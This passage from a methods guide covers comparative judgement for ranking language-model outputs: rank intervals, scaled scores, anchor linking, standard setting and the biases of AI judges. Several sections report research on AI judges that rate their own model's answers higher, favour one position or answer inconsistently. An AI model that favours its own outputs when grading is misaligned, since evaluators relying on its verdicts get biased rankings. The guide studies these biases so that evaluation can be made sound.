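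The adjusted score is not necessarily fairer, because the adjustment also removes any real quality that comes with length. The adjustment also doesn't correct for influences that nobody measured, such as a confident tone. Reporting both scores shows how much a model's rank depends on style.

The evaluator can use style control to compare the five models, but not to correct the scores of the forty individual summaries. Each summary has only one length, so the data cannot separate the effect of length on its score from the effect of everything else. The evaluator can plot scores against length and, if longer summaries score higher, ask judges to compare versions of the same summary edited to different lengths.

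### Warning signs and remedies

| Warning sign | Likely causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability well below 0.8 | Texts of similar quality, too few comparisons or a divided panel | Look at the spread of scores, then collect more judgements or compare groups of judges |
| Very high reliability after a few adaptive rounds | Inflation from adaptive pairing | Have judges compare every pair in a subset, or recruit a second panel |
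| Split-half correlations that vary widely | A small or divided panel | Fit separate scales for groups that may want different things |
| A judge with infit above 1.2 | Chance, carelessness or different values | Repeat the surprising pairs and ask the judge for reasons |
| A text with infit above 1.2 | Mixed strengths and faults, or a display problem | Read the text and the judges' comments |
| Very quick choices, or nearly all on one side | Careless or partial reading | Repeat some pairs and replace the judgements if they don't hold up |
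| A cycle that survives many comparisons | Changing standards or a divided panel | Check individual judges' choices and make the question more specific |
| Scores that rise with length | A preference for length, or better coverage in longer texts | Compare versions of different lengths, and report model scores with and without style control |
| Judges who miss planted errors | Fluent or confident writing, or no time to check the source | Fact-check every text separately |

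## Reporting ranks, scaled scores or grades

An evaluator who trusts the fitted scale still has to choose how to report it, and every option omits some information. Ranks omit the size of the gaps between outputs. Suppose three summaries have quality estimates of 2.0, 1.9 and −1.5 logits. Estimates of 2.0, −1.4 and −1.5 would give the same ranks, but the top summary should beat the second in about 52% of comparisons in the first case and 97% in the other.

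Scaled scores keep the gaps too, but they don't show how good the texts are.

Grades show whether a text reached a standard, if someone has set one. They hide differences within a grade and exaggerate small differences across a boundary. With a pass mark at 1.95 logits, the summary at 2.0 would pass and the one at 1.9 would fail, although judges could hardly tell them apart.

### When a rank is enough

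Ranks need the fewest assumptions. The order of the texts is the same whether the analyst reports logits, strengths or scores out of 100. Ranks are also easy to understand, since a manager who doesn't know what a logit is will still know what "third out of forty" means.

Ranks are enough for picking one winner. If the evaluator will publish one summary and discard the other 39, the leader's margin doesn't change the choice. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal summaries also does little harm, because a summary scored 1.9 would still win 48% of its comparisons with one scored 2.0.

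A model's rank depends on which other models are in the pool. If the developer of the top model entered four versions of it instead of one, a rival just below them would fall from second to fifth without getting any worse.

Ranks also exaggerate small differences where many texts have similar scores. No More Marking's *What are scaled scores?* suggests a classroom demonstration in which pupils line up by height, then one from the middle takes off their shoes and finds a new place in the line. Summaries can shift in the same way. If the forty summaries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 logit, an average summary that loses half a logit drops about eight places, while one near the top drops only about two. Half a logit is roughly the standard error of an estimate after 20 comparisons, so a summary ranked 20th could easily have come 12th or 28th.

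### Confidence intervals for ranks

A confidence interval for a rank gives the range of ranks an item could plausibly hold. The usual way to build one is to test every pair of items for a difference. An item's best plausible rank is one more than the number of items clearly better than it, and its worst is the total number of items minus the number clearly worse than it.

Suppose an evaluator has compared five models on forty reports, with forty choices for each pair of models. If the choices are independent, the difference between two models' estimates has a standard error of about 0.21 logits. A gap of 0.42 logits would be enough to separate two models chosen in advance. But there are ten pairs, and if all five models were equally good, an evaluator who tested every pair this way would find at least one false difference more than a quarter of the time. To be 95% confident in all ten results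 at once, the evaluator needs a gap of about 0.6 logits.

| Model | Quality estimate | Rank | Clearly better models | Clearly worse models | Interval for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | None | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | None | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | None | E | 1 to 4 |
| D | −0.3 | 4 | A, B | None | 3 to 5 |
| E | −0.8 | 5 | A, B, C | None | 4 to 5 |

After 400 judgements, the evaluator can't say which model is best, but the intervals do support weaker claims. Under the rule in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), a model is certainly in the top *k* if its worst plausible rank is *k* or better, and certainly outside if its best plausible rank is worse than *k*. A and B are therefore in the top three, E is not, and C and D remain undecided. Separating A from B would take roughly 300 more comparisons between them,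 even if the gap really is 0.2 logits. With a gap of that size, A wins only 55% of the time, so choosing the cheaper model would often make more sense.

Checking whether the intervals around individual scores overlap can give the wrong answer about which scores differ. Here the intervals for A (0.33 to 0.87) and C (−0.17 to 0.37) overlap slightly, yet a test of that pair alone would show a difference, because the gap of 0.5 between their scores exceeds the threshold of 0.42. A ranking depends on the differences between scores, so it needs intervals for those differences, as Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) argue in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*.

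The other shortcut is the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times to see how much the ranks move. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) tested it on simulated leaderboards. The bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no two models were equal, but only 66% when some were. The counting method's intervals contained them at least 98% of the time in both cases. The bootstrap fails with ties because the redrawn data mostly preserve any lead that one of the equal models gained by luck.

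When the data do not support a full order, the evaluator can report a partial one. In the example, A and B are better than D and E, C is better than E, and the other comparisons are unsettled. Avelar Menendez and colleagues did this for five models, using about 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The estimated order changed with prompt length, and for long prompts the votes could not separate several of the models.

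That result also raises the question of how a model would rank on an untested kind of document. An evaluator with eight kinds of document could build a confidence interval for the model's rank on each kind, then take the range from the best rank in any interval to the worst. If each interval has 95% confidence, Neuhof and Benjamini's theorem guarantees that this range will contain the model's rank on a ninth kind at least 73% of the time. The ninth kind has to come from the same population as the others, so the guarantee would not extend from business reports to poetry.

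### Two votes out of 57,477

When the top models on a leaderboard are close, a few votes can decide which one leads. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Their program estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the Bradley–Terry model to confirm that the order has changed.

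In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes from the GPT-4 era, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

Both decisive votes were losses to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such votes matter most because a vote changes a score in proportion to how surprising the result is. A loss that had a 5% chance lowers a model's score almost twice as much as a loss in an even match. When the researchers had a language model assess the two votes, it rated both as unlike what a typical user would prefer.

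The result describes the worst case, in which the two votes are chosen deliberately to change the leader. Removing two votes at random would almost never change it, and even deliberate removal can do so only if the top models are nearly tied. The sensible conclusion is that the votes did not show which of the two GPT-4 versions people preferred. The problem also occurs outside chatbot rankings, as in a similar analysis of the NBA where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

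MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, looked much more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions and the experts explain the difference. But these percentages can mislead, because each choice is a larger share of a small exercise, which can therefore seem robust when its ranking is mostly luck. In the five-model example, A beats B in 22 of their 40 comparisons, and removing ten of those wins would put B first. That is 2.5% of the 400 judgements, nearly as high as MT-bench's figure, although A's lead is no larger than its standard error. A confidence interval is the better test of whether a lead is real, while the removal check is more useful for finding odd choices that someone should read.

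### What scaled scores add, and how they mislead

Scaled scores show a reader that A and B are close and that E is well behind. If the evaluator also publishes the number of points per logit, the reader can convert any gap into an expected win rate and decide whether a model's lead is worth its price. An evaluator who wants to know how much a new prompt improved the summaries also needs scaled scores, because a large improvement may not change any ranks and a tiny one may change several.

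The conversion from logits to points can distort the picture. With No More Marking's conversion, a single bad text can change every other score. In the earlier example, estimates from −2.8 to 3.2 became scores from 6 to 30, at 4 points per logit. Suppose someone adds a very weak text at −6.8 and the other gaps stay the same. The same 24 points now have to cover 10 logits:

24 / 10 = 2.4 points per logit

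Two texts that were 4 points apart are now 2.4 points apart, although judges distinguish them just as well as before. The text that used to be last rises from 6 to 15.6 because it is now 4 logits above the bottom. With a pass mark of 15, that text would have failed before and would pass now.

RM Compare's *Transforming 'True Scores' to scaled scores to facilitate grading* describes a different conversion, which applies the logistic function to each estimate and rescales the result to run from 1 to 100. An outlier can't stretch this scale, but differences near the ends are compressed. A one-logit gap becomes 23 points just above the middle, between estimates of 0 and 1, but only 3 points between 3 and 4.

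The converted scores aren't linear, although RM Compare presents the conversion as a way to meet people's expectation that they will be. It says that people tend to read 80% as twice as good as 40%. A text on 80 should beat one on 40 in about 86% of comparisons, but a text on 20 should beat one on 10 in only about 70%. The score is better understood as roughly the percentage of comparisons that a text would win against an opponent whose score was zero before the conversion.

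*JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026), a benchmark of Japanese–English translation, reports scores from 0 to 10 that are compressed in the same way. Its top two models scored 9.94 and 9.89, a gap of 0.05, which implies that the first would win about 65% of their comparisons. Two models in the middle scored 5.12 and 4.67, a gap nine times as large, but the better one would win only about 54%.

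An evaluator can avoid both problems by fixing the conversion before the judging, for example at 50 points plus 10 for each logit. A gap of one logit is then always worth 10 points, and the conversion does not depend on which texts are judged. Scores may occasionally fall below 0 or rise above 100, but this matters less than keeping the value of a point constant.

### Linking two rounds of model outputs

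Even with a fixed conversion, a score of 60 may represent different levels of quality in March and September, because each exercise has its own zero. The same summary scores higher among weak texts than among strong ones.

Anchor texts solve this by appearing in both exercises. No More Marking's *Using anchors to link judging sessions* says that one anchor is not enough and reports very stable links when a fifth of the texts in the new task were anchors. No More Marking's *Using Anchor sets to measure progress over time* recommends around ten anchors, chosen to represent the whole range.

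Suppose the evaluator scored the 40 summaries in March, and three new models summarise the same eight reports in September. The evaluator adds eight of the March summaries to the 24 new ones as anchors and has judges compare all 32, without telling them which are old. Fitting the September choices separately gives the anchors new score estimates.

| Anchor | March estimate | September estimate | Difference |
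|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1 | −2.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −1.3 | −2.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −1.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −1.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.05 | −0.85 | 0.90 |

Between March and September, the anchors' estimates fell by 0.9 logits on average because the other summaries were stronger, not because the anchors got worse. Adding 0.9 to every September estimate puts the new summaries on the March scale.

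The adjustment can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the best model averaged 0.8 in March and the best new model averages 0.6 in September. Without the link, the new model appears slightly worse. On the March scale it averages 1.5, which is 0.7 logits above the old model, so its summaries should win about 67% of comparisons with the old model's.

The link has its own error. The eight differences have a standard deviation of 0.57, so their average has a standard error of 0.57/√8, or about 0.2 logits. With the error in the two models' averages added, the 95% interval for the new model's lead runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.3 logits. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

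The table also helps to check the link. The anchors' estimates have almost the same spread in both rounds (standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.5), so the size of a logit has probably not changed. If one anchor had fallen by 3 logits, the evaluator would need to read it, because the September judges might have noticed an error that the March judges missed.

No More Marking's software links tasks slightly differently. It fixes each anchor at its old True Score and estimates the other texts' scores relative to these anchors. The new task's average is then no longer zero, and No More Marking points out that a lower average means the later work was worse. Because the anchors' scores are fixed, the results won't show whether judges now see an anchor differently, so it is worth also fitting the new round without fixed anchors.

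### When the reports change too

Keeping the same eight reports makes linking easier, but developers may tune their models to reports they have seen. With new reports, judges would have to allow for some being harder to summarise than others.

Exam boards face the same problem when they compare work from two different papers. Researchers at Ofqual, England's exam regulator, tested how well examiners handle it in *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025). The examiners compared pupils' answers from pairs of test booklets and tried to allow for any difference in difficulty, which Ofqual already knew from statistical analysis of thousands of pupils' results. Across 17 exercises, the equivalent marks derived from the examiners' choices were on average within 1 mark out of 25 of the statistical results in English writing, and within 1 to 2 marks out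 of 50 in mathematics.

Those errors are small, but some were systematic. When two mathematics booklets differed in difficulty by more than 1.5 marks, judges usually allowed too little for the difference and so favoured work on the easier booklet. The English booklets were equally difficult, so they provide no evidence about this bias. If the September reports were harder than the March ones, judges would probably underrate the new models' summaries.

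A safer method is to anchor on models instead of texts. Some of the old models summarise the new reports too, so every comparison can be between summaries of the same report. JP-TL-Bench works this way. A language model compares each new model's translations of 70 passages with those of the same 20 anchor models, making 1,400 comparisons per candidate. The software fits each candidate separately with the stored results for the anchors, so a later candidate can't change an earlier one's score. Lin and Lensenmayer also number the versions of their anchor set and warn that scores from different major versions are not directly comparable.

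The anchors were chosen from nearly 200 models so that their win rates ran from about 2% to 96% in fairly even steps. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that the choice of anchor affects the ranking, and that a middling model is best if there is room for only one. An anchor that beats nearly every other model produces the same result against a good model and a poor one. Companies withdraw old models, so an evaluator who plans a second round should have today's models summarise some spare reports now and keep the summaries.

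### Deciding whether a text is good enough

Linking holds a standard constant, but someone has to set the standard first. Bramley (2020) notes in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* that the measurement literature treats linking and standard setting as separate activities. Neither a rank nor a scaled score can set a standard, because one of the forty summaries will rank first even if all of them are bad.

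One remedy is to include texts whose standard people already know. The evaluator could ask editors for five older summaries they considered only just publishable and add them to the pool. Suppose these average −0.4 logits, which sets the line for publishable work. A new summary at −0.3 is above the line, but its estimate has a standard error of about 0.5, and the line's is about 0.2. To be 95% sure that a summary is above the line, the evaluator would need an estimate of about 0.5. Summaries between −0.4 and 0.5 need more judgements or an editor's decision.

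Experts can also set cut-off scores on the finished scale. In an undated post, No More Marking describes doing this for two standards of pupils' writing in New Zealand. Teachers said where they thought each cut-off should go, and the company averaged their answers, which gave scaled scores of 503 for level 2 of the curriculum and 592 for working towards level 3.

In England, the company usually relies on national statistics instead. It checks that the participating schools are representative by looking at their results in government tests, then awards grades in the national proportions. If 2.5% of pupils nationally get the top grade in their exams at 16, the top 2.5% in the company's assessment get it too. This keeps its grading in line with the national system, but the method doesn't transfer to model outputs, which have no national distribution. If the same 2.5% were applied to the forty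 summaries, exactly one would always get the top grade.

No More Marking argues that keeping a standard constant matters more than how it is set. It therefore includes scripts from one assessment in the next, so that a scaled score of 503 means the same each time. Exam boards have used comparative judgement for a similar purpose. Comparative judgement was a key source of evidence for grade boundaries in three qualifications in autumn 2020, according to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Research Matters 39* (2025).

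The company's argument holds for tracking progress, because even a badly placed line shows whether more pupils are crossing it. It is much weaker for approving a release, because if the editors set the line too low, keeping it there means approving poor summaries every time.

For the forty summaries, five editors could each read a shuffled selection without seeing the scores and say which ones they would publish. The evaluator would then set the cut-off at the score where about half of their answers are yes. If the editors' individual cut-offs differ widely, the evaluator should report the spread as well as the average. If the editors reject many high-scoring summaries and accept many low-scoring ones, the scale is not measuring fitness to publish, and no cut-off on it will reliably separate the summaries they would publish from the rest.

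Human-written texts in the pool provide a more practical standard, because an organisation may only need to know whether the models do as well as the people who write the summaries now. For this comparison, the pool should include ordinary work by several writers.

The most direct remedy is a separate rating, such as a yes-or-no check for serious errors. This catches a summary that judges like best but nobody should publish. A release decision usually concerns future outputs too, and a small sample provides only limited evidence about those. If none of a model's 40 summaries has a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. With 200 clean summaries, that upper limit falls to about 1.5%.

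### Double Marker

No More Marking's customers wanted exam marks as well as a relative scale. Teachers in England run mock national exams and want pupils to learn how the exam boards' mark schemes work, but a score that places a pupil relative to other pupils doesn't show what mark the essay would get. The company built Double Marker in 2026 to supply those marks and piloted it with 14 schools in June and July.

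The system combines comparisons with ratings. First, a language model compares the pupils' answers, and the results for each question go on a scale shared by all the schools, from 0 to the maximum mark. No More Marking acknowledges that the best answer automatically gets 40 out of 40 at this stage, even if it doesn't deserve 40 under the mark scheme.

Teachers then mark a small sample with the mark scheme, about six or seven scripts each, without seeing the marks from the comparisons. The software uses the teachers' marks to adjust the whole scale. Suppose, as a simplified example, that answers at 40 on the comparison scale get an average of 33 from teachers, and answers at 10 get 9. A straight line through those points gives:

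mark = 0.8 × comparison score + 1

An answer at 20 would then receive 17 marks, although no teacher had read it.

No More Marking's routine aims to reduce both *bias*, the average difference between the two sets of marks, and *distance*, how far apart they are on individual answers. If the system gave half of the answers 5 marks too many and the other half 5 too few, the bias would be zero even though every mark would be wrong. When a teacher's mark and the comparison score differ greatly, the software flags the answer and a senior marker makes the final decision, according to the company's guide for schools, *Double Marker*.

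The design uses people's time well, because the comparisons produce the order and the teachers only have to locate it on the mark scheme. But the final marks can't be more accurate, on average, than the teachers' marking. If the teachers are generous, the adjustment raises every pupil's mark. The company calls the pilot very successful and reports that heads of department found the marks accurate, but it gives no figures comparing the results with independent marking.

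An evaluator could use the same design for the forty summaries. Judges would compare all of them, and editors would rate ten, spread across the full scale, against written criteria for publication. The evaluator would then use those ten ratings to convert the other thirty estimates into ratings. This works only if the editors' ratings rise steadily with the estimates. If they don't, the judges are rewarding different qualities from those in the criteria, and the evaluator needs to find out why before reporting either the estimates or the ratings.

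### Matching the result to its purpose

An overall scale is little help in diagnosing faults. An inaccurate summary and a dull one can have the same estimated score, and only a judge's comments, marked errors or separate ratings will show the difference. For the other common purposes, the fitted scale is useful once the evaluator adds the information it lacks.

| Purpose | What to report | What to add | What to avoid |
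|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Quality estimates, with an interval for each rank | Price and speed, for models that the judges could not separate | Naming a winner when the top models are nearly tied |
| Tracking progress | Scaled scores with a fixed number of points per logit | Anchors in every round, and the standard error of the link | Comparing ranks or scores from unlinked rounds |
| Approving a release | The share of outputs that reach a set standard | A separate check of each output for serious errors | Treating first place as a pass |
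| Diagnosing faults | Marked errors, or ratings on a few separate criteria | Judges' reasons for a sample of their choices | Relying on a single overall score |

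## Sharing the judging with language models

Human judges account for most of the cost of the exercises described so far. A panel would take about 19 hours to make the 400 choices needed to put the forty summaries on one scale, while a language model could make them in minutes. But the model's choices may favour different qualities from those of the people it replaces.

### No More Marking's AI judges

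No More Marking first asked language models to mark each piece of writing separately. Its *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports that these marks correlated at only 0.5 with the same pupils' scores on another assessment, whereas human comparative judgement usually reaches 0.7 or more. The company then asked the models to choose between two pieces, which worked better, as it did for the automated graders in JudgmentBench.

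Since 2025, the company has let schools mix human and AI judges, and it recommends that AI make about 90% of the judgements. A model transcribes the pupils' handwriting and chooses the better piece in each pair it judges, and the human and AI choices all go into one scale. If each text appears in twenty comparisons, people still judge about two of them.

The company's main evidence is how often AI and teachers choose the same text. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could ‘revolutionise’ assessment* reports that AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions in the 2025 trial. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that AI agreed with 83% of 133,983 human decisions in a later assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils aged 11 to 14. By April 2026, the company put typical agreement at 82–83%, compared with about 85% between two humans. Agreement on history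 essays was lower, at 77%.

The company has also compared whole groups of schools. In one assessment of Year 3 pupils, aged seven and eight, almost half the schools chose to use AI judges. The AI-judged and human-judged groups both averaged 493 points, with standard deviations of 39 and 46. A pupil two standard deviations above average would have 571 points in the AI-judged group and 585 in the human-judged group. No More Marking isn't sure why the AI scores were less spread out. The schools chose their own method, so the pupils in the two groups may have differed.

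The matching averages are weak evidence, because an AI that put the pupils in random order could produce the same average. The company's comparison with earlier results is a better test. About 23,000 of the pupils had taken a similar assessment, judged entirely by humans, eight months earlier, and the company reports that the AI and human scores both correlated highly with those results.

### Why consistency is not enough

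AI judges agree with each other more than human judges do, and their scales usually have higher internal reliability. Christodoulou and Wheadon explained in *The black box of AI assessment* (April 2026) that this does not prove the scores are valid, because an AI that measured only essay length would also be highly consistent.

They therefore offer three other kinds of evidence: the AI agrees with people, pupils' scores correlate from one session to the next, and scores rise with age along the curve that earlier research would predict. A simple count of essay length might pass the last two tests as well, because older children write more and a child who writes a lot in one session will probably write a lot in the next. A measure of the wrong thing is less likely to agree with people, but high average agreement can still hide a bias that affects a minority of texts.

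In the assessment of 70,000 pieces, AI and teachers disagreed on 22,913 decisions. Half of these involved texts no more than 15 points apart on the company's 300-to-700 scale, and only 324 involved gaps above 80 points. When staff read the largest disagreements, they concluded that teachers had clicked the wrong button or let poor handwriting mislead them. As of February 2026, they had not yet found a major disagreement in which the AI judge was wrong, according to No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026). However, the AI sometimes improved a pupil's writing while transcribing it, which could lead to a wrong decision.

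This breakdown can be misleading when AI makes 90% of the judgements, because the gap between two scores then mostly reflects the AI's opinion. If the AI judges shared a mistaken preference, a teacher who did not share it would appear to have made a large error. A reader can detect this by checking the texts, preferably before knowing which one the AI chose.

### From pupils' essays to generated text

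Agreement between judges depends on how much the texts differ in quality, so agreement on pupils' essays is a poor guide to agreement on the forty summaries. If the summaries' quality has a standard deviation of 1 logit, two people following the Bradley–Terry model would agree on only about 64% of random pairs. An AI judge that matched people 64% of the time might be as good as another person, so the evaluator needs to measure human agreement on the summaries.

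A test on generated marketing ideas gave much less encouraging results than the school assessments. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, asked 678 people who work in advertising, marketing and strategy to compare ideas from 16 models for 100 brands. The participants made 11,012 comparisons without knowing which model had written each idea. Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then assessed the same pairs in both orders, using three prompts.

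The researchers ranked the models separately for three kinds of task, which gave 27 correlations between an AI ranking and a human one, ranging from 0.04 to 0.63 with a median of 0.33. Changing the judge made a large difference to the correlation. With one prompt, Claude's ranking for "wild ideas" correlated with the human ranking at 0.60, and Gemini's at 0.27.

Bhat and colleagues conclude that AI judges cannot replace experts here, but the human rankings were uncertain too. Overall, the best model would beat the worst in only 61% of comparisons. Each model appeared in roughly 460 comparisons per task type, which gives a standard error of about 0.09 logits, while the gap between the best and worst models was rarely above 0.3 logits. A second panel of professionals might not have reproduced the first panel's order closely either.

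### Matching the average without matching the order

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested whether giving AI judges example texts with known marks brings their marking into line with people's. Five human markers gave sets of short physics essays an average of 66.3 out of 100, while five AI models working without guidance averaged 52.4. With a mark scheme and example essays from five points in the human range, the models averaged 64.0.

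The combined AI marks were now 3.2 marks away from the average human mark, while two human markers typically differed by 6.8. But the rank correlation between the AI and human marks was 0.034, so the AI's order was almost unrelated to the human one. The models had picked up the range of likely marks from the examples, and they gave marks close to the middle of it.

However, the human markers barely agreed on the order either, with an average correlation of 0.054 between pairs of markers. With so little agreement, even a perfect marker's order would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the average of the five human marks. We therefore can't tell from these essays how well AI judges would do where people agree. On scientific plots, where the features of good work are easier to see, the AI and human orders had correlations of at least 0.83.

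These were marks rather than comparisons, but an evaluator could make the same mistake with a scaled score. Converting the AI's quality estimates to the same average and spread as the human ones would make the two sets look alike even if the AI had ordered the outputs at random. Agreement also may not transfer between settings. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model, prompt and institution* is the title of a 2026 paper. An evaluator should expect to repeat the check after changing the model or the prompt.

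### Models that favour their own outputs

An AI judge may be one of the models under evaluation, or closely related to one. Its choices alone cannot show whether it is biased, because a strong model should often prefer its own answers on quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for not separating bias from justified preference.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated self-preference from answer quality by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, including those whose answers the others ranked poorly. Showing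 the names reduced the effect by 0.09 places, so hiding them is not a remedy.

Self-preference isn't universal. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), judges scored selections instead of generated prose. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring, but returned when the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own, whether or not the label was true. In the physics study, AI markers gave AI-written essays lower marks than human-written ones, while people gave both about the same.

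One plausible explanation is that judges favour a familiar style, which is visible in prose but not in a bare selection. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the bias was stronger for outputs that the judge recognised as its own, though familiarity did not explain all of it. For the forty summaries, the simplest protection is a judge from a company that made none of the five models. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can use several judges and exclude each one from pairs that include its own model's work.

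### Position bias

Human judges have only a slight preference for the left-hand text, which they chose in 51% of more than 37 million decisions on No More Marking's platform. When the company asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make 398 comparisons of children's stories and then repeated them with the texts' positions swapped, 23% of the model's decisions changed.

Newer models vary widely in how strongly they favour one position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins departed from 50% for 21 judges, and found differences from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The preferred position varies too. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs of machine-written summaries. It chose whichever text came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one.

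The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, which gives neither text an advantage. But averaging does not recover the information lost to the bias. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good texts 90% of the time, and text A is really one logit better than text B. A wins 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second. The average is 60%, so A appears to be only 0.4 logits better.

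Many changes of verdict are harmless, because they involve texts of nearly equal quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small models judge 200 pupils' essays with known human scores and 200 texts of varying difficulty. On the essays, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap in 62% of the closest pairs and 84% of the most distant ones. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict in only 34% of all pairs, yet its final ranking matched the human scores about as well as GPT-5.4-mini's. Across all the tests, the accuracy of the ranking correlated strongly with consistency on distant pairs (0.90) but only weakly with consistency on close pairs (0.25).

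### Cycles in model judgements

Like people, language models can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened when a judge compared answers from three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular on 4% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in ability and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were circular on 21% to 23% of prompts whichever models it judged, close to the 25% expected from random choices.

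Position bias caused some but not all of the contradictions. The contradictions matter most when an evaluator compares every model with a single baseline, because a different baseline can then produce a different ranking. Xu and colleagues got more stable rankings by comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model. They found no cycles in the overall win rates after averaging over prompts and both presentation orders.

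Brocai and Becker found no complete cycles among the texts either, once they treated a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. Nearly all the contradictions involved ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. One would expect this from a judge that can detect the large gap between A and C but not the two smaller ones.

### Estimating the judges and the texts together

An evaluator with several AI judges could simply average their choices, but a judge who guesses would then count as much as a good one. BT-sigma, which Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, introduced, adds a parameter σ<sub>k</sub> for each judge *k* to the Bradley–Terry model:

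P(judge *k* prefers A) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub>)/σ<sub>k</sub></sup>)

A judge with a small σ<sub>k</sub> responds strongly to differences in quality. If A is one logit better than B, a judge with a σ<sub>k</sub> of 0.5 should prefer A with 88% probability, and one with a σ<sub>k</sub> of 2 with only 62%. The method works as follows:

1. Each judge compares every pair in both orders. The software records the probability the model gives to each answer, not just its final choice.
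2. The software averages the two orders, so that the probabilities for A and B add up to 100%.
3. It gives every text a provisional quality estimate and every judge a provisional σ<sub>k</sub>, then calculates the probabilities that these values predict.
4. It adjusts both sets of values together until the predictions fit the recorded probabilities as well as possible. Judges whose answers are decisive and fit a common scale end up with a small σ<sub>k</sub> and more influence on the scores.

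BT-sigma needs no human judgements, but the gain is modest. Eight small open-weight models judged machine-written summaries of 100 news articles, with 16 summaries per article. The average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.505 with BT-sigma, 0.494 with a Bradley–Terry model that treated the judges alike and 0.452 with simple averaging. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504, but an evaluator without human ratings wouldn't have known to pick it.

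BT-sigma's reliability estimate mostly measures consistency. Across the eight judges, it correlated at 0.90 with freedom from cycles and at 0.72 with agreement with people. Suppose three AI judges consistently prefer longer summaries and a fourth consistently prefers accurate ones. The scale that best fits all their choices will mostly measure length. The fourth judge's choices will fit that scale badly, so the software will raise that judge's σ<sub>k</sub> and reduce its influence, although it is the only one judging what the evaluator cares about.

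Qian and colleagues acknowledge that no method can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority without outside evidence. Collecting more AI judgements makes this worse, because the standard errors shrink around the wrong scores. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a similar model in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, and likewise warn that a judge's parameter measures sensitivity to the fitted ranking, not correctness.

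Position bias can also make a good judge look unreliable, even after averaging over both orders, because it makes the judge seem less sensitive to quality. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, therefore include terms in their model for each judge's preference for a position, for longer answers and for its own model family. On one set of chatbot answers, correcting for position moved GPT-4 ahead of Claude v1 into first place, which matched the human votes. But, like Arena's style control, the model corrects only for the biases it includes. In some designs it also can't separate favouritism towards a family from that family's real quality, because both would produce the same choices.

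### A procedure for the forty summaries

Human choices supply the outside evidence that the AI judges cannot provide about themselves. The evaluator can collect and use them in four steps.

Two people could first independently judge each of 100 pairs, chosen so that every summary appears in five pairs. These 200 judgements use half of the original budget and estimate how often people agree, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The AI then judges the same pairs in both orders. If the evaluator changes the prompt to improve the AI's agreement with people, the final check needs new pairs.

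**2. Compare choices by the size of the quality gap.** The gaps should come from a scale fitted to the human choices alone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the expected rates are:

| Gap between the texts | A person chooses the stronger text | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 logits | 62% | 53% |
| 1 logit | 73% | 61% |
| 2 logits | 88% | 79% |
| 3 logits | 95% | 91% |

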